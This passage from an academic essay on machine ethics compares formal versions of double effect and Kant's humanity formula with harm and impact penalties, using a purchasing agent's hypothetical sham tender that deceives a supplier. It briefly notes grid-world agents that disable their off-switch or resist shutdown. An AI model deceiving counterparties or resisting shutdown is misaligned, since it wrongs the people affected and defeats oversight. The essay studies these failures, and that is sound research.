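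The deletion test avoids this. Bea's loss involves Bea, so the prover deletes everything that mentions her, including her bid. The discount no longer follows, and F4 forbids the plan if the designer recorded her loss. This helps anyone who wants to detect use, because the test checks whether the plan depends on the person, not on her injury. In effect, the test changes what the doctrine forbids, much as Quinn did, without requiring a measure of closeness.

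This advantage is easily lost. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a different definition for planning software, which builds plans out of steps with listed preconditions and effects. Under their definition, one effect is a means to a second if the first is a precondition of some step and a later step produces the second. No step of the sham tender requires Bea to lose money, so her loss is again a side effect.

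The table compares Bentzen's test with the deletion test, assuming that the designer records each harm separately from the event that causes it.

| Case | But-for test on the harm (Bentzen) | Deletion test (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) | Verdict one would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | Passes | Passes | Pass, on the usual view |
| Footbridge | Passes | Fails | Fail |
| Loop | Passes | Fails | Disputed |
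| Man stuck in the cave | Passes | Passes | Fail |
| Dentist's drill | Passes | Fails | Pass |
| Bulk order | Passes | Passes | Pass, as far as use is concerned |
| Sham tender | Passes | Fails | Fail |
| Honest tender, with Bea informed | Passes | Fails | Pass |

The deletion test fails to count the death of the man in the cave as a means because he is an obstacle. Without him the explorers would walk out, so the test treats his death as a side effect. It treats an attacker's death the same way. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) simulated an AI system that guards guns and can lock them. Their prover took less than a second to show that the system must lock the weapon of a gunman who wanted to fire, and 3 seconds to show that it must not lock the gun of someone shooting the gunman to save four police officers. That verdict suits self-defence,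 but the deletion test does not distinguish a gunman from an innocent man who is stuck. This is a serious gap for double effect, though it matters less for Kant's prohibition, since removing an obstacle is not a way of using anyone.

The test can also miss that a plan uses people as means, because F4 considers one bad effect at a time. Suppose a terror bomber kills a thousand civilians to make the enemy surrender. If the prover deletes any one of them, the other 999 deaths still bring about the surrender, so each death counts as a side effect and the bombing satisfies F4. A backup plan creates the same problem. If the purchasing agent plans to ask Carl's firm should Bea not bid, the agent still gets a discount when the prover deletes Bea. To catch these cases, the prover would have to delete groups of people together, along with any fallback plans that involve others, much as the definitions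 of intention fix several outcomes at once.

The deletion test sometimes removes too much. Suppose the worker on the side track radioed the bystander to warn her about the trolley. Without him, she would not have known, and the five would have died. His death is still a side effect of turning the trolley, but the test counts it as a means. Thomson's version handles this better because it removes the person only just before the agent acts, after the warning has arrived.

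The result also depends on how the knowledge base describes each action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe switching in terms of a trolley and two tracks, but their description of pushing includes the person, so deleting that person also deletes the push. If someone described the same switch as "send the trolley to where the third person is standing", the prover would delete that action too, and the two people would die. The harm to the third person would then count as a means instead of a side effect.

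A repaired test would still fail to distinguish using people from using them *merely* as means. The honest tender would fail the test because preparing a bid costs Bea something and the discount depends on her. A taxi ride would also fail if the knowledge base records that driving makes the driver tired. Both Bea and the driver may have accepted these burdens for the sake of a contract or a fare, but none of conditions F1 to F4 tests for consent. If the agent refunds Bea's costs in the sham tender and the designer records no other harm to her, the plan has no bad effect for F4 to examine, so the program would permit the deception.

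## Kant's humanity formula written in a causal model

Lindner and Bentzen give the most detailed formalization of the humanity formula. It requires that anyone an action treats as a means also benefit from one of the action's goals. Unlike double effect, this requirement does not depend on harm.

### The definitions

Lindner and Bentzen use a structural causal model in which every variable is either true or false. The designer specifies:

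- the actions open to the agent, of which it performs exactly one
- background conditions that the agent does not control, such as whether an accident has happened
- the consequences, each with an equation
- the goals of each action
- the people to consider, including the agent
- an *affects* relation, which lists the actions and consequences that affect each person and marks each effect as positive or negative

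An action treats a person *as an end* if

1. at least one of its goals affects that person positively, and
2. none of its goals affects that person negatively.

Lindner and Bentzen give two definitions of treating someone *as a means* and leave the designer to choose between them. Here, X ⇝ Y means "X is a but-for cause of Y", and v is either the action itself or one of its consequences.

- Reading 1: for some v, action ⇝ v, v affects the person, and v ⇝ one of the goals.
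- Reading 2: for some v, action ⇝ v, and v affects the person.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

The two readings disagree about the side-track case. If the lone worker survived after the bystander turned the trolley, the five would still live, so his death does not cause their survival. Reading 1 therefore permits turning the trolley, as Lindner and Bentzen say in a shorter version of their paper. Reading 2 forbids it, because the turn kills the worker and no goal benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by treating someone as a means. Reading 2 also covers side effects, so it is a rule about everyone an action affects.

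Under these definitions, anything true is trivially a but-for cause of itself, which is why v can be the action itself. It also means that when an action achieves a goal, everyone the goal affects counts as treated as a means. The rule therefore forbids achieving any goal that is bad for someone. If the designer lists the supplier among the people to consider and records a discount as bad for the supplier, the purchasing agent may not haggle for one.

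### Kant's cases

In the first case, Bob is in severe pain and wants to kill himself. His death is the goal in the model, and the suicide affects him and causes his death, so he treats himself as a means. Lindner and Bentzen argue that he cannot benefit from being dead, because he will no longer exist, so he does not treat himself as an end and the suicide is impermissible. This verdict depends on which goal the designer chooses. Bob wants to die to escape the pain, and if the designer made relief the goal and recorded it as good for him, the same rule would permit the suicide.

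If Bob instead has his leg amputated to save his life, the operation harms him but his survival benefits him. He treats himself as both a means and an end, so the rule permits the amputation, although the doctrine of double effect, strictly applied, forbids it.

The rule can also be stricter than double effect. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, but it is not one of Bob's goals, so he treats Alice merely as a means and the rule forbids the gift. Double effect and utilitarianism both permit it, since nobody suffers and everyone ends up happier. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, the rule permits the gift. Lindner and Bentzen call the original gift immoral, but this is hard to accept, because many people would think less of Bob's motive without thinking that he was wrong to give the flowers.

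In their version of the false promise, Bob borrows $100 from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. The loan affects Alice, and the goal is bad for her, so the rule forbids it. But Kant's borrower may want only the cash, while foreseeing that he will not repay it. Suppose the designer makes having cash the only goal and records the harm to Alice only under "Bob never repays". The failure to repay is then a side effect, so under Reading 1 Bob does not treat Alice as a means, and the rule permits the false promise.

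Kant also recognized wider duties, such as helping others. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of this duty, Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The rule permits both, because Bob does not use Alice if he walks away. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a *meritorious principle*, which requires the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits her, while refraining has no goal in the model, so Bob must rescue her.

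This result no longer holds if Bob refrains in order to enjoy a free afternoon, because that goal benefits one person, just as the rescue does. Lindner and Bentzen let the agent choose freely between actions that benefit equally many people, so Bob may let Alice drown. They mention a possible second condition, preventing as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances, which would require the rescue.

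The choice of equations can also change the verdict. Lindner and Bentzen write that Alice drowns if there is an accident and Bob does not rescue her. One could replace "does not rescue her" with "refrains". Since Bob must either rescue her or refrain, the two equations always give the same outcome. But refraining is a but-for cause of her drowning only under the second equation, so Reading 2 forbids it there.

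Lindner and Bentzen concede that they cannot handle Kant's last example, in which Bob could become a great artist but prefers to be lazy. Laziness and art both benefit Bob, so the meritorious principle does not favour either. Kant thought that laziness fails to advance humanity, but Lindner and Bentzen do not know what advancing humanity involves beyond making people feel happy. Adding an audience that would enjoy Bob's art would give the right verdict, but not for Kant's reason, which was that Bob owed this duty to himself.

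### The HERA software

The software library HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) implements the rule. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) introduced the library in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* to check actions against several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. A designer describes the situation in a short file that lists the actions, equations, people, effects and goals. For the suicide case, the program outputs that Bob treats himself as a means but not as an end, and that the action is impermissible.

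Teachers have used the library too. *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, asks students to model the suicide and the false promise. The newest version of the Python package listed on its piwheels release page, *ethics*, dates from October 2019.

HERA computes a verdict from the model but does not check whether the model is right. This matters more here than in an ordinary causal model because the designer also decides what the goals are and which events affect whom.

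### Where to record an effect

Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss business deals, but their rule is easy to apply to Bea's case. Suppose she is the only person to consider and the discount is the agent's only goal.

| Plan | What the designer records as affecting Bea | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk order | Her late delivery | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Bulk order | The bulk order itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
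| Sham tender | Preparing her bid | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sham tender | Only her loss of 3 | Permitted | Forbidden |

Reading 2 forbids both plans, so it does not separate using Bea from merely affecting her. Reading 1 separates them correctly if the designer records the effects under the late delivery and the bid. It also has an advantage over double effect, because it forbids the sham tender even if the agent refunds Bea's costs. Preparing a bid still affects her, and none of the agent's goals benefits her.

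But the designer can reverse either verdict, even the one in the side-track case, by moving the effect to a different variable. Lindner and Bentzen record the effect on the lone worker under his death, but in the amputation and the false promise they record a harm under the action itself. Suppose we leave the tracks and the trolley unchanged but record that turning the trolley affects the worker negatively. Turning it causes the five to survive, so the bystander now treats the worker as a means under Reading 1, and the rule forbids the turn.

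The opposite mistake can occur in the footbridge case. If the designer records the man's death as the only event that affects him, Reading 1 permits the push, because the impact, not his death, saves the five.

One possible convention is to record an effect under the first consequence that happens to the person or involves them, and never under the agent's action. For the worker, that consequence would be the trolley hitting him; for the man on the footbridge, his fall; and for Bea, either her late delivery or her bid. Reading 1 then gives the usual verdicts in all four cases. It also forbids blowing up the man in the cave, since the explosion both affects him and clears the exit. But someone still has to decide what counts as happening to a person.

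### Whose benefit must be a goal

Lindner and Bentzen use two examples to show how demanding Kant's principle is. They accept that even a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among their goals, and that someone fighting off a murderer must aim at something like keeping the murderer out of jail.

They seem to show instead that the definition of treating someone as an end is too narrow. Most passengers think of the fare as a cost and don't particularly want the driver to earn it. On the consent accounts, this is acceptable because the driver agreed to the ride. Under Lindner and Bentzen's rule, a purchasing agent that only wants to save money could not permissibly buy from anyone. The honest tender would also be impermissible unless one of the agent's goals was for Bea to win the contract, but most honest buyers just want the best offer.

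The requirement is also very easy to satisfy, because the definition does not require that a goal influence the agent's choice, or even that the action achieve it. A designer could add "Bea gets practice at bidding" to the goals of the sham tender and mark it as good for her. The agent would then count as treating Bea as an end, and the rule would permit the plan, although the agent would send the same request and Bea would still lose 3.

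The rule also permits more extreme acts. Suppose the surgeon who wants a healthy visitor's organs gives him a free lunch before killing him, and one of the surgeon's goals is for the visitor to enjoy it. That goal benefits the visitor, and no goal affects him negatively, because his death is not a goal. The rule therefore permits the surgery.

The guarantee test could remove fake goals from the list. If Bea were certain to get practice at bidding anyway, the agent would still send the sham request to get its discount, so it does not intend her practice. But a surgeon might sincerely enjoy feeding his visitors. To exclude him, the rule would have to compare the size of the benefit with the size of the harm, and the model records only whether each effect is positive or negative.

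### Consent and deception

The model of the false promise has a variable for borrowing the money and one for keeping it forever, but none for the promise itself or for what Alice believes or agrees to. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) gives the more usual explanation that the false promise is wrong because it deceives the lender and puts them in a situation they have not consented to.

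Leaving this out can make the rule too strict or too lenient. If Alice knew that Bob would keep the $100 and gladly gave it to him, a designer might still record the lost money as bad for her. The rule would then forbid Bob from accepting her gift. Now suppose the purchasing agent pays Bea 5 for a bid that costs her 3 to prepare, and sincerely has her profit as a goal. The rule permits the sham tender, even though Bea still believes that she is competing for a contract.

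Consent has to be a separate condition, because adding a variable for Bea's false belief and recording it as bad for her would not help. Her false belief is not one of the agent's goals, so the agent would still treat her as an end by benefiting her.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, include consent in a logical principle of respect for autonomy. An agent may not adopt a plan that it must rationally regard as inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. Two plans are inconsistent if the reasons for both could apply at once but the agents could not carry out both actions. In their example, someone pulls a man out of the path of a car he has not seen. This respects his autonomy, because he planned to cross the street only if no cars were coming.

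The principle works better against force than against deception. Bea's plan to bid for contracts is compatible with the agent's plan to ask for a bid it will ignore, and the agent needs her to carry out her plan. The sham tender therefore seems to respect her autonomy as Kim and colleagues define it. Another principle would have to forbid it, and their version of Kant's universal-law test might do so.

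### Two bidders where one would do

But-for causes are a further weakness. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a single sham request to both Bea and Carl's firm, and either bid would be enough to get the discount:

- Bea bids = request
- Carl bids = request
- discount = Bea bids or Carl bids

Either Bea's or Carl's bid alone would have brought the discount, so neither bid is a but-for cause of it. If the designer records the effects on Bea and Carl under their bids, the agent does not treat either of them as a means under Reading 1. The agent has therefore made the plan permissible by deceiving a second firm.

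Lindner and Bentzen do not consider this case, but they concede that their definition fails in similar ones. In their example, someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison, so the shot is not a but-for cause of his death. They refer readers to Halpern for more sophisticated definitions of causation.

If Carl is only a backup whom the agent would ask if Bea declined, holding his inaction fixed shows that her bid is a cause, as in the Suzy and Billy case. When both firms bid, holding Carl's bid fixed does not show this, because the discount would follow even without Bea's bid. But Halpern also counts several events together as a cause if changing all of them would prevent the effect and changing only some of them would not. Bea's and Carl's bids together meet this condition. Reading 1 would therefore have to be worded so that someone is treated as a means if what affects them is *part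 of* a cause of the goal.

This repair does not make the rule too broad in the bulk order. The discount never depends on Bea's late delivery, so the delivery is not part of any such set. Under the guarantee test, the agent also intends both bids in the double sham, because it would not ask for either bid if that bid were certain to arrive without a request.

### Obstacles

Reading 1 does not distinguish using someone from getting them out of the way. When the usher pushes a spectator aside to reach the falling child, the push moves him, being moved affects him, and his moving is a but-for cause of the rescue, so under Reading 1 she treats him as a means. Unless she also aims to benefit him in some way, the rule forbids her to save the child this way. The same goes for Bea when the purchasing agent gets her truck booking cancelled.

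A designer could build Thomson's disappearance test into the model by adding a background variable for each person's presence. An agent would then treat someone as a means only if it would also fail to achieve its goal if that person were absent. For the double sham, the program would have to switch off Bea's and Carl's variables together.

### Formalizing the universal-law formula instead

Other researchers have formalized Kant's first version of the categorical imperative, the formula of universal law, which tells people to act only on maxims they can also will to be universal laws. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways for a machine to apply it: deducing actions directly from facts, using commonsense reasoning that allows for exceptions, or revising a set of commitments to keep it coherent. Lindner and Bentzen point out that he did not work out a formalization.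 *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a consistency test may be almost empty, since it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

Two later systems avoid this by following Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) represents a maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal, and implements the test in the theorem prover Isabelle. Singh assumes that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it, and the program proves from this that lying is wrong. It permits joking because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

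Singh also applies the program to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard argues that one may lie to him because he is hiding his own intentions. The program's result, that the lie is permissible, may be right, but the program does not reproduce her reasoning. The proof does not use the assumptions that encode her argument, and those assumptions were too weak to generate a prohibition.

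Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses a different logic to judge maxims, which combine an action with its purpose. A maxim is permissible if an agent can will it, and will that everyone acts on it, without contradiction. This distinguishes a killer who cuts someone with a knife from a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life. The surgeon's maxim is permissible because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon acted on it.

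In Olson's proof about the false promise, Karli wants travel money and considers making a false promise to Jan. One premise is that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. Under this premise, Karli's own false promise is enough to prevent Jan from believing her. The contradiction therefore arises even if nobody else acts on her maxim, so the proof doesn't need to universalize it. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional dishonesty and that the logic needs a way to express "few" and "most".

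Neither system needs a notion of use. They would probably forbid the sham tender, because firms would stop bidding if every buyer invited bids just to put pressure on its supplier. They would permit the taxi ride and the usher's push, which would still work if everyone did the same. These verdicts are better than the ones Lindner and Bentzen's rule gives. But the explanation is about whether the trick would keep working and leaves out what the agent does to Bea, so an auditor would need another test to find out whom a plan used.

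Moshe Kroy (1976) partly formalized both the universal-law formula and the humanity formula but implemented neither. Singh later programmed Kroy's version of the universal-law formula and ran it through eight tests drawn from the philosophical literature, such as whether a system can forbid violence as well as broken promises. Kroy's version passed two of the tests, and Singh's own version passed all eight.

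Olson criticizes Lindner and Bentzen for relying on an informal and subjective notion of what affects a person. The trolley case and Bea's bid support this criticism, but universal-law systems have a similar problem with how maxims are described. Olson notes that a murder might pass if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. Singh describes a man whose maxim is to lie for money when his name is John Doe. Few people share his name, so his lies would still work if everyone adopted the maxim. Similarly, the purchasing agent could restrict its maxim to sham tenders sent to firms owned by someone called Bea.

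## How the prohibition differs from penalties on harm and impact

Every rule so far depends on how someone describes an agent's goals, its maxims or its effects on people. Many AI researchers have instead tried subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward when it harms people or changes the world too much, which looks simpler. If such a penalty ruled out the same plans as the prohibition, nobody would need to define what it means to use someone.

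### Harm measured against a default action

On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. The designer picks a default action ā, such as giving a patient no treatment. If the agent does a and outcome y follows, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* would have followed ā, given a and y) × max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)).

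The sum runs over every outcome y\* that might have followed the default, and U is the utility of the person affected. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents cases where the default would have been worse for the person from canceling out cases where it would have been better. The agent then maximizes U − λh, where λ is its *harm aversion*.

Suppose half of all untreated patients die of a disease. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so an agent that only counts survivors has no reason to prefer one to the other. But treatment 1 kills no one who would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0. Half the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, and an agent with any λ above 0 prefers treatment 1.

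Giving a lower reward for deaths that follow treatment 2 would not achieve the same result in general. Richens and colleagues proved that if outcomes matter to the person affected and an objective depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, then some change in how actions produce outcomes will lead the agent to cause needless harm, even if it retrains.

For similar reasons, an observer cannot read the harm off the results. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, showed that someone who sees only the results of an agent's decisions can put bounds on the harm the agent expects to cause, but cannot find its exact value. If 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones survive, the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. (Their printed formula uses the chance that a treated patient survives where it needs the chance that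 the patient dies.)

A harm penalty, unlike ordinary risk aversion, distinguishes losses the agent causes from losses that would have happened anyway. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and finds a trade that would add a guaranteed $10 to her return. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, but a risk-averse assistant never does, whatever its degree of risk aversion. It scales the investment up or down, or cancels it, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them.

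The penalty can also reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Applying it to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole showed that a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's benefit by only 2%.

### Harm measured against a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* d instead of a default action. An action a harms someone if

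1. the actual outcome o is worse for them than d, and
2. for some alternative a′, doing a rather than a′ caused o rather than an outcome o′ that is better for them.

"Caused" here is Halpern's refined notion, which allows one to hold some events fixed at what actually happened. In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, set the amount of harm at

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

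using whichever alternative makes this largest.

The default does much of the work. If a diner leaves no tip, the waiter would have been better off with one. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm in the United States, where waiters can expect a tip, but not in European countries where they can't. Richens and colleagues can get the same verdicts by changing the default action. The two definitions disagree about other cases:

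| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | Harms nobody | Harms 16% of patients |
| Treatment 2 | Harms 10% | Harms 20% |
| Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have | No harm overall, but harm along the direct path | Harm |
| A self-driving car hits a fence and injures its driver, avoiding a worse crash | No harm, compared with doing nothing | Harm, though not "strict" harm |
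| An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom a sniper then shoots; a second sniper would have shot him during a rescue | No harm | Harm |

The 16% are patients who die under treatment 1 but would have survived under treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative. They object to using "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. This is a problem for a strongly harm-averse agent. Treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment is worth 0.5, so if only treatment 2 is available, an agent with λ above 3 leaves the patient untreated. An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* from 2026 finds the same issue in precision medicine, where researchers disagree about whether to give the probability of harm extra weight.

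Richens and colleagues use the case of the soldier to argue against the rival definition. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of his death. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, and it seems wrong to say that the officer harmed him.

They deal with the stolen golf clubs by measuring harm along selected causal paths. Ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, they find that Alice directly harmed Bob. This method requires someone to choose the paths, and two of their cases have identical causal models but seem to need different choices. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob before Eve can torture him to death. They use only the direct path for the theft, which gives a harm of 1, and all paths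 for the shooting, which gives a harm of 0. They justify the second choice by noting that Alice fired because of what Eve would otherwise have done. So even a measure of harm may need information about the agent's reasons, which its formula does not contain.

### Penalties on impact

A penalty on harm requires the agent to know what is good for people. Researchers designed impact penalties to avoid this by discouraging large changes of any kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward at each step of

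task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the two states differ and β is a weight.

The obvious baselines for an impact penalty create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by simulating what follows so that delayed effects count.

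Their measure of difference, *relative reachability*, is the average over all states s of

max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)),

where R(x, s) is higher the more easily the agent can get from x to s. Breaking a hundred vases cuts the agent off from more states than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any change in how well it could still achieve them:

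penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took that action in state s. The designer scales the penalty, multiplies it by λ and subtracts it from the reward for the main task. Turner and colleagues count gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could resist shutdown without penalty.

They tested this in small grid worlds with randomly generated extra goals. With as few as five of these goals, the agent learned, for example, to reach its target without pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would be stuck. The simplest version still disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown was two steps away.

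Both methods measure what the *agent* can still do. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) suggested that attention to other agents would complement them, and Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built such attention into the reward. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected value of the final state to others,

leaving out a discount for time. The weights are "caring coefficients", and with α₂ at 0 the agent is purely selfish. In another version, the value to others cannot exceed what it was at the start, so the agent loses reward by making others worse off but gains none by making them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might still do damage and then do just enough good to make up for it. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) continues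 this line of work for side effects among several agents.

Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain how an impact penalty allows intended effects. One agent is crossing a room and could save a little time by walking into a vase. Another has to make an omelette and must break some eggs. Suppose the reward is 1 for the shortcut and 10 for the omelette, and the penalty for breaking either the vase or the eggs is 5. The first agent walks around the vase and the second breaks the eggs. They act differently because their rewards differ in size, and the penalty does not depend on whether the broken object is a means to the agent's goal. With a large enough reward for speed, the first agent would break the vase too.

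### Use and harm come apart

| | The plan harms someone | The plan harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| It uses someone | Footbridge; sham tender | Bob's flowers for Alice, meant only to please Celia; sham tender with Bea's costs refunded |
| It uses nobody | Side track; bulk order; garage fire | An order that the supplier can fill without delaying anyone |

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend its destruction, and he harms Alice without using her.

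A harm penalty applies to the whole left-hand column. The prohibition applies only to the top row, and there only to plans that use someone *merely* as a means. Suppose an agent values each life saved at 1 and has a penalty of λ for each death it causes. It values turning the trolley onto the side track and pushing the man off the footbridge at 5 − λ each, so it does both if λ is below 5 and neither if λ is above 5. No value of λ gives the usual verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley but not push the man.

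The purchasing agent has the same problem. Let the default action be doing nothing, which leaves both the agent and Bea at 0. In the bulk order and in the sham tender the agent gains 9 and Bea loses 3, so the harm is 3 for each plan under the first formula. It is also 3 under the second if Bea's default utility is 0. The agent's score is therefore 9 − 3λ for either plan:

| λ | Bulk order | Sham tender | Either plan, with 3 refunded to Bea |
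|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Caring coefficients do not help, because the agent's score is then α₁ × 9 − α₂ × 3 in both cases.

Once λ is above 1, the agent does best by refunding Bea's loss, which removes the penalty. In the bulk order, this fixes the main problem, which was her loss. But in the sham tender, Bea still believes that the tender is a real competition, and no increase in λ gives the agent a reason to tell her otherwise.

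A firm that bids in an *honest* tender and is not chosen also loses 3. So a penalty on Bea's actual loss is the same whether the agent deceived her or she lost to a better offer.

### Why no penalty on results can detect use

A better-designed penalty might distinguish the bulk order from the sham tender, but it could do so through differences other than use. For example, the order ties up trucks, while the tender produces a document. To test whether a penalty can detect use itself, we need two situations that differ only in use.

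Suppose the purchasing agent can choose whether to publish a request for bids, and Bea bids if and only if it does. In the first situation, the supplier cuts its price because it sees Bea's bid. In the second, the supplier cuts its price as soon as it sees the request, and would do so even if nobody bid.

```
Chain            request  -->  bid  -->  discount

Common cause     bid  <--  request  -->  discount
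```

Bea loses 3 whenever she bids. With 1 for "discount" and 0 for "no discount", the two models compare as follows:

| | Chain | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes the request | 1 | 1 |
| The agent does not publish it | 0 | 0 |
| The agent publishes it, but we intervene to prevent the bid | 0 | 1 |
| The agent does not publish it, but we intervene to supply the bid | 1 | 0 |

The argument then goes as follows:

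1. The agent has two choices, and each has the same results in both models: the same bid, the same loss to Bea and the same discount.
2. A penalty on results takes these results as its only inputs.
3. So the penalty is the same in both models, whatever its formula and weight.
4. In the chain, Bea's bid helps the agent get the discount. In the common-cause model, it contributes nothing.
5. So the agent uses her bid in one model and not in the other, and no penalty on results can register the difference.

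Only interventions on the bid separate the models, and the agent has no way of carrying them out. The guarantee test relies on supplying the bid. If Bea's bid were certain to arrive, the agent could stay silent in the chain and still get its discount, so it intends the bid there. In the common-cause model it would still have to publish the request. (It may wrong Bea there as well, by inviting her to compete for a contract that does not exist, but her work is a side effect.)

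Counterfactual harm also fails to distinguish the two models, even though it requires more than statistics about outcomes. It depends on what would have happened to the same person if the agent had chosen differently, and in both models Bea would have kept her 3 without the request. Path-specific harm and the definition from Beckers and colleagues can go further, because they hold events between the action and the outcome fixed, which is a kind of intervention. But detecting use requires finding what caused the agent's gain. These definitions look for what caused Bea's loss, and the bid causes her loss in both models.

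Impact penalties fail here for the same reason, as long as the agent's later choices also have the same results in both models. The argument would not apply if the agent could destroy the bid before the supplier saw it, because its options would then include preventing the bid. The results would also differ if Bea sometimes failed to bid for reasons of her own, since the discount would then disappear only in the chain. A designer could also write a penalty that took account of Bea's power to block the discount, which she has only in the chain. But calculating that power means removing her bid and seeing what follows, so the penalty would include a test for use.

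Bellot and colleagues give a medical example of the same phenomenon. Their two models agree on how each treatment affects every patient's blood pressure and recovery, but they disagree on what happens if a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at a certain level. In the first model, 80% of patients then recover with treatment A and 20% with treatment B. In the second model, 40% recover with A and 80% with B. A doctor who knew only the treatments' effects without the second drug could not determine which treatment to combine with it.

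### Whether the difference matters

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, could accept every step of this argument and conclude that we should stop caring whether someone is used. Bea loses 3 in both models. She would be no better off if she learned afterwards that the supplier had never looked at her bid. It is not obvious why anyone should design a purchasing system to avoid one situation more than the other.

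They can also explain much of what seems wrong with sham tenders. When buyers run shams, firms stop trusting requests for bids, and honest buyers then get fewer offers. If a sham caused 30 in such losses and a bulk order caused none, a penalty with λ at 1 would rule out the sham but not the bulk order. However, these losses arise mostly when people find out. A sham that stays secret causes only the loss of 3, so a consequentialist has to say that it is no worse than the bulk order, though there may be good reasons to train systems never to rely on secrecy. Defenders of the prohibition think that Bea has a complaint even if she never learns of the sham. Better causal modelling will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about ethics.

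People who object to using someone may really be objecting to singling out a victim. *Quantifying Harm* points out that people find it especially troubling when a policy concentrates all the risk on one person instead of giving everyone a small chance of harm. A designer could give concentrated risks extra weight, which might explain why an organ lottery would seem less bad than a surgeon picking out one visitor. But the extra weight does not explain why people judge the two trolley cases differently, since one identifiable person is certain to die in each, whether on the side track or at the footbridge.

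A more practical argument for penalties is that wrongful use usually leaves the victim worse off. The surgeon's victim loses his life, the deceived lender loses his money and the mugger's victim loses $100. A penalty for reducing what others can do or obtain would count all of these losses, and a designer who wants to prevent them may not care whether the system rejects a plan because it harms someone or because it uses them. Plans that leave the victim no worse off, such as the refunded sham, tend to be less serious. Many people would say that a penalty of 0 is correct in the case of the flowers.

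This probably works for most everyday decisions, where the gain from wronging someone is small compared with their loss. It is less reliable when the stakes are high, because a large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty. Penalties are also not always easier to compute than intentions. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an action harms someone, by their definition, is likely to take exponential time in the worst case, although they expect most practical models to be small.

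### Damage that the prohibition ignores

Suppose the bulk order delayed deliveries to a thousand firms and each firm lost 3 as a result. The agent would still not be using any of them, so the prohibition would not rule out the plan. Under a harm penalty, the plan is worth 9 − 3,000λ, so the agent rejects it for any λ above 0.003.

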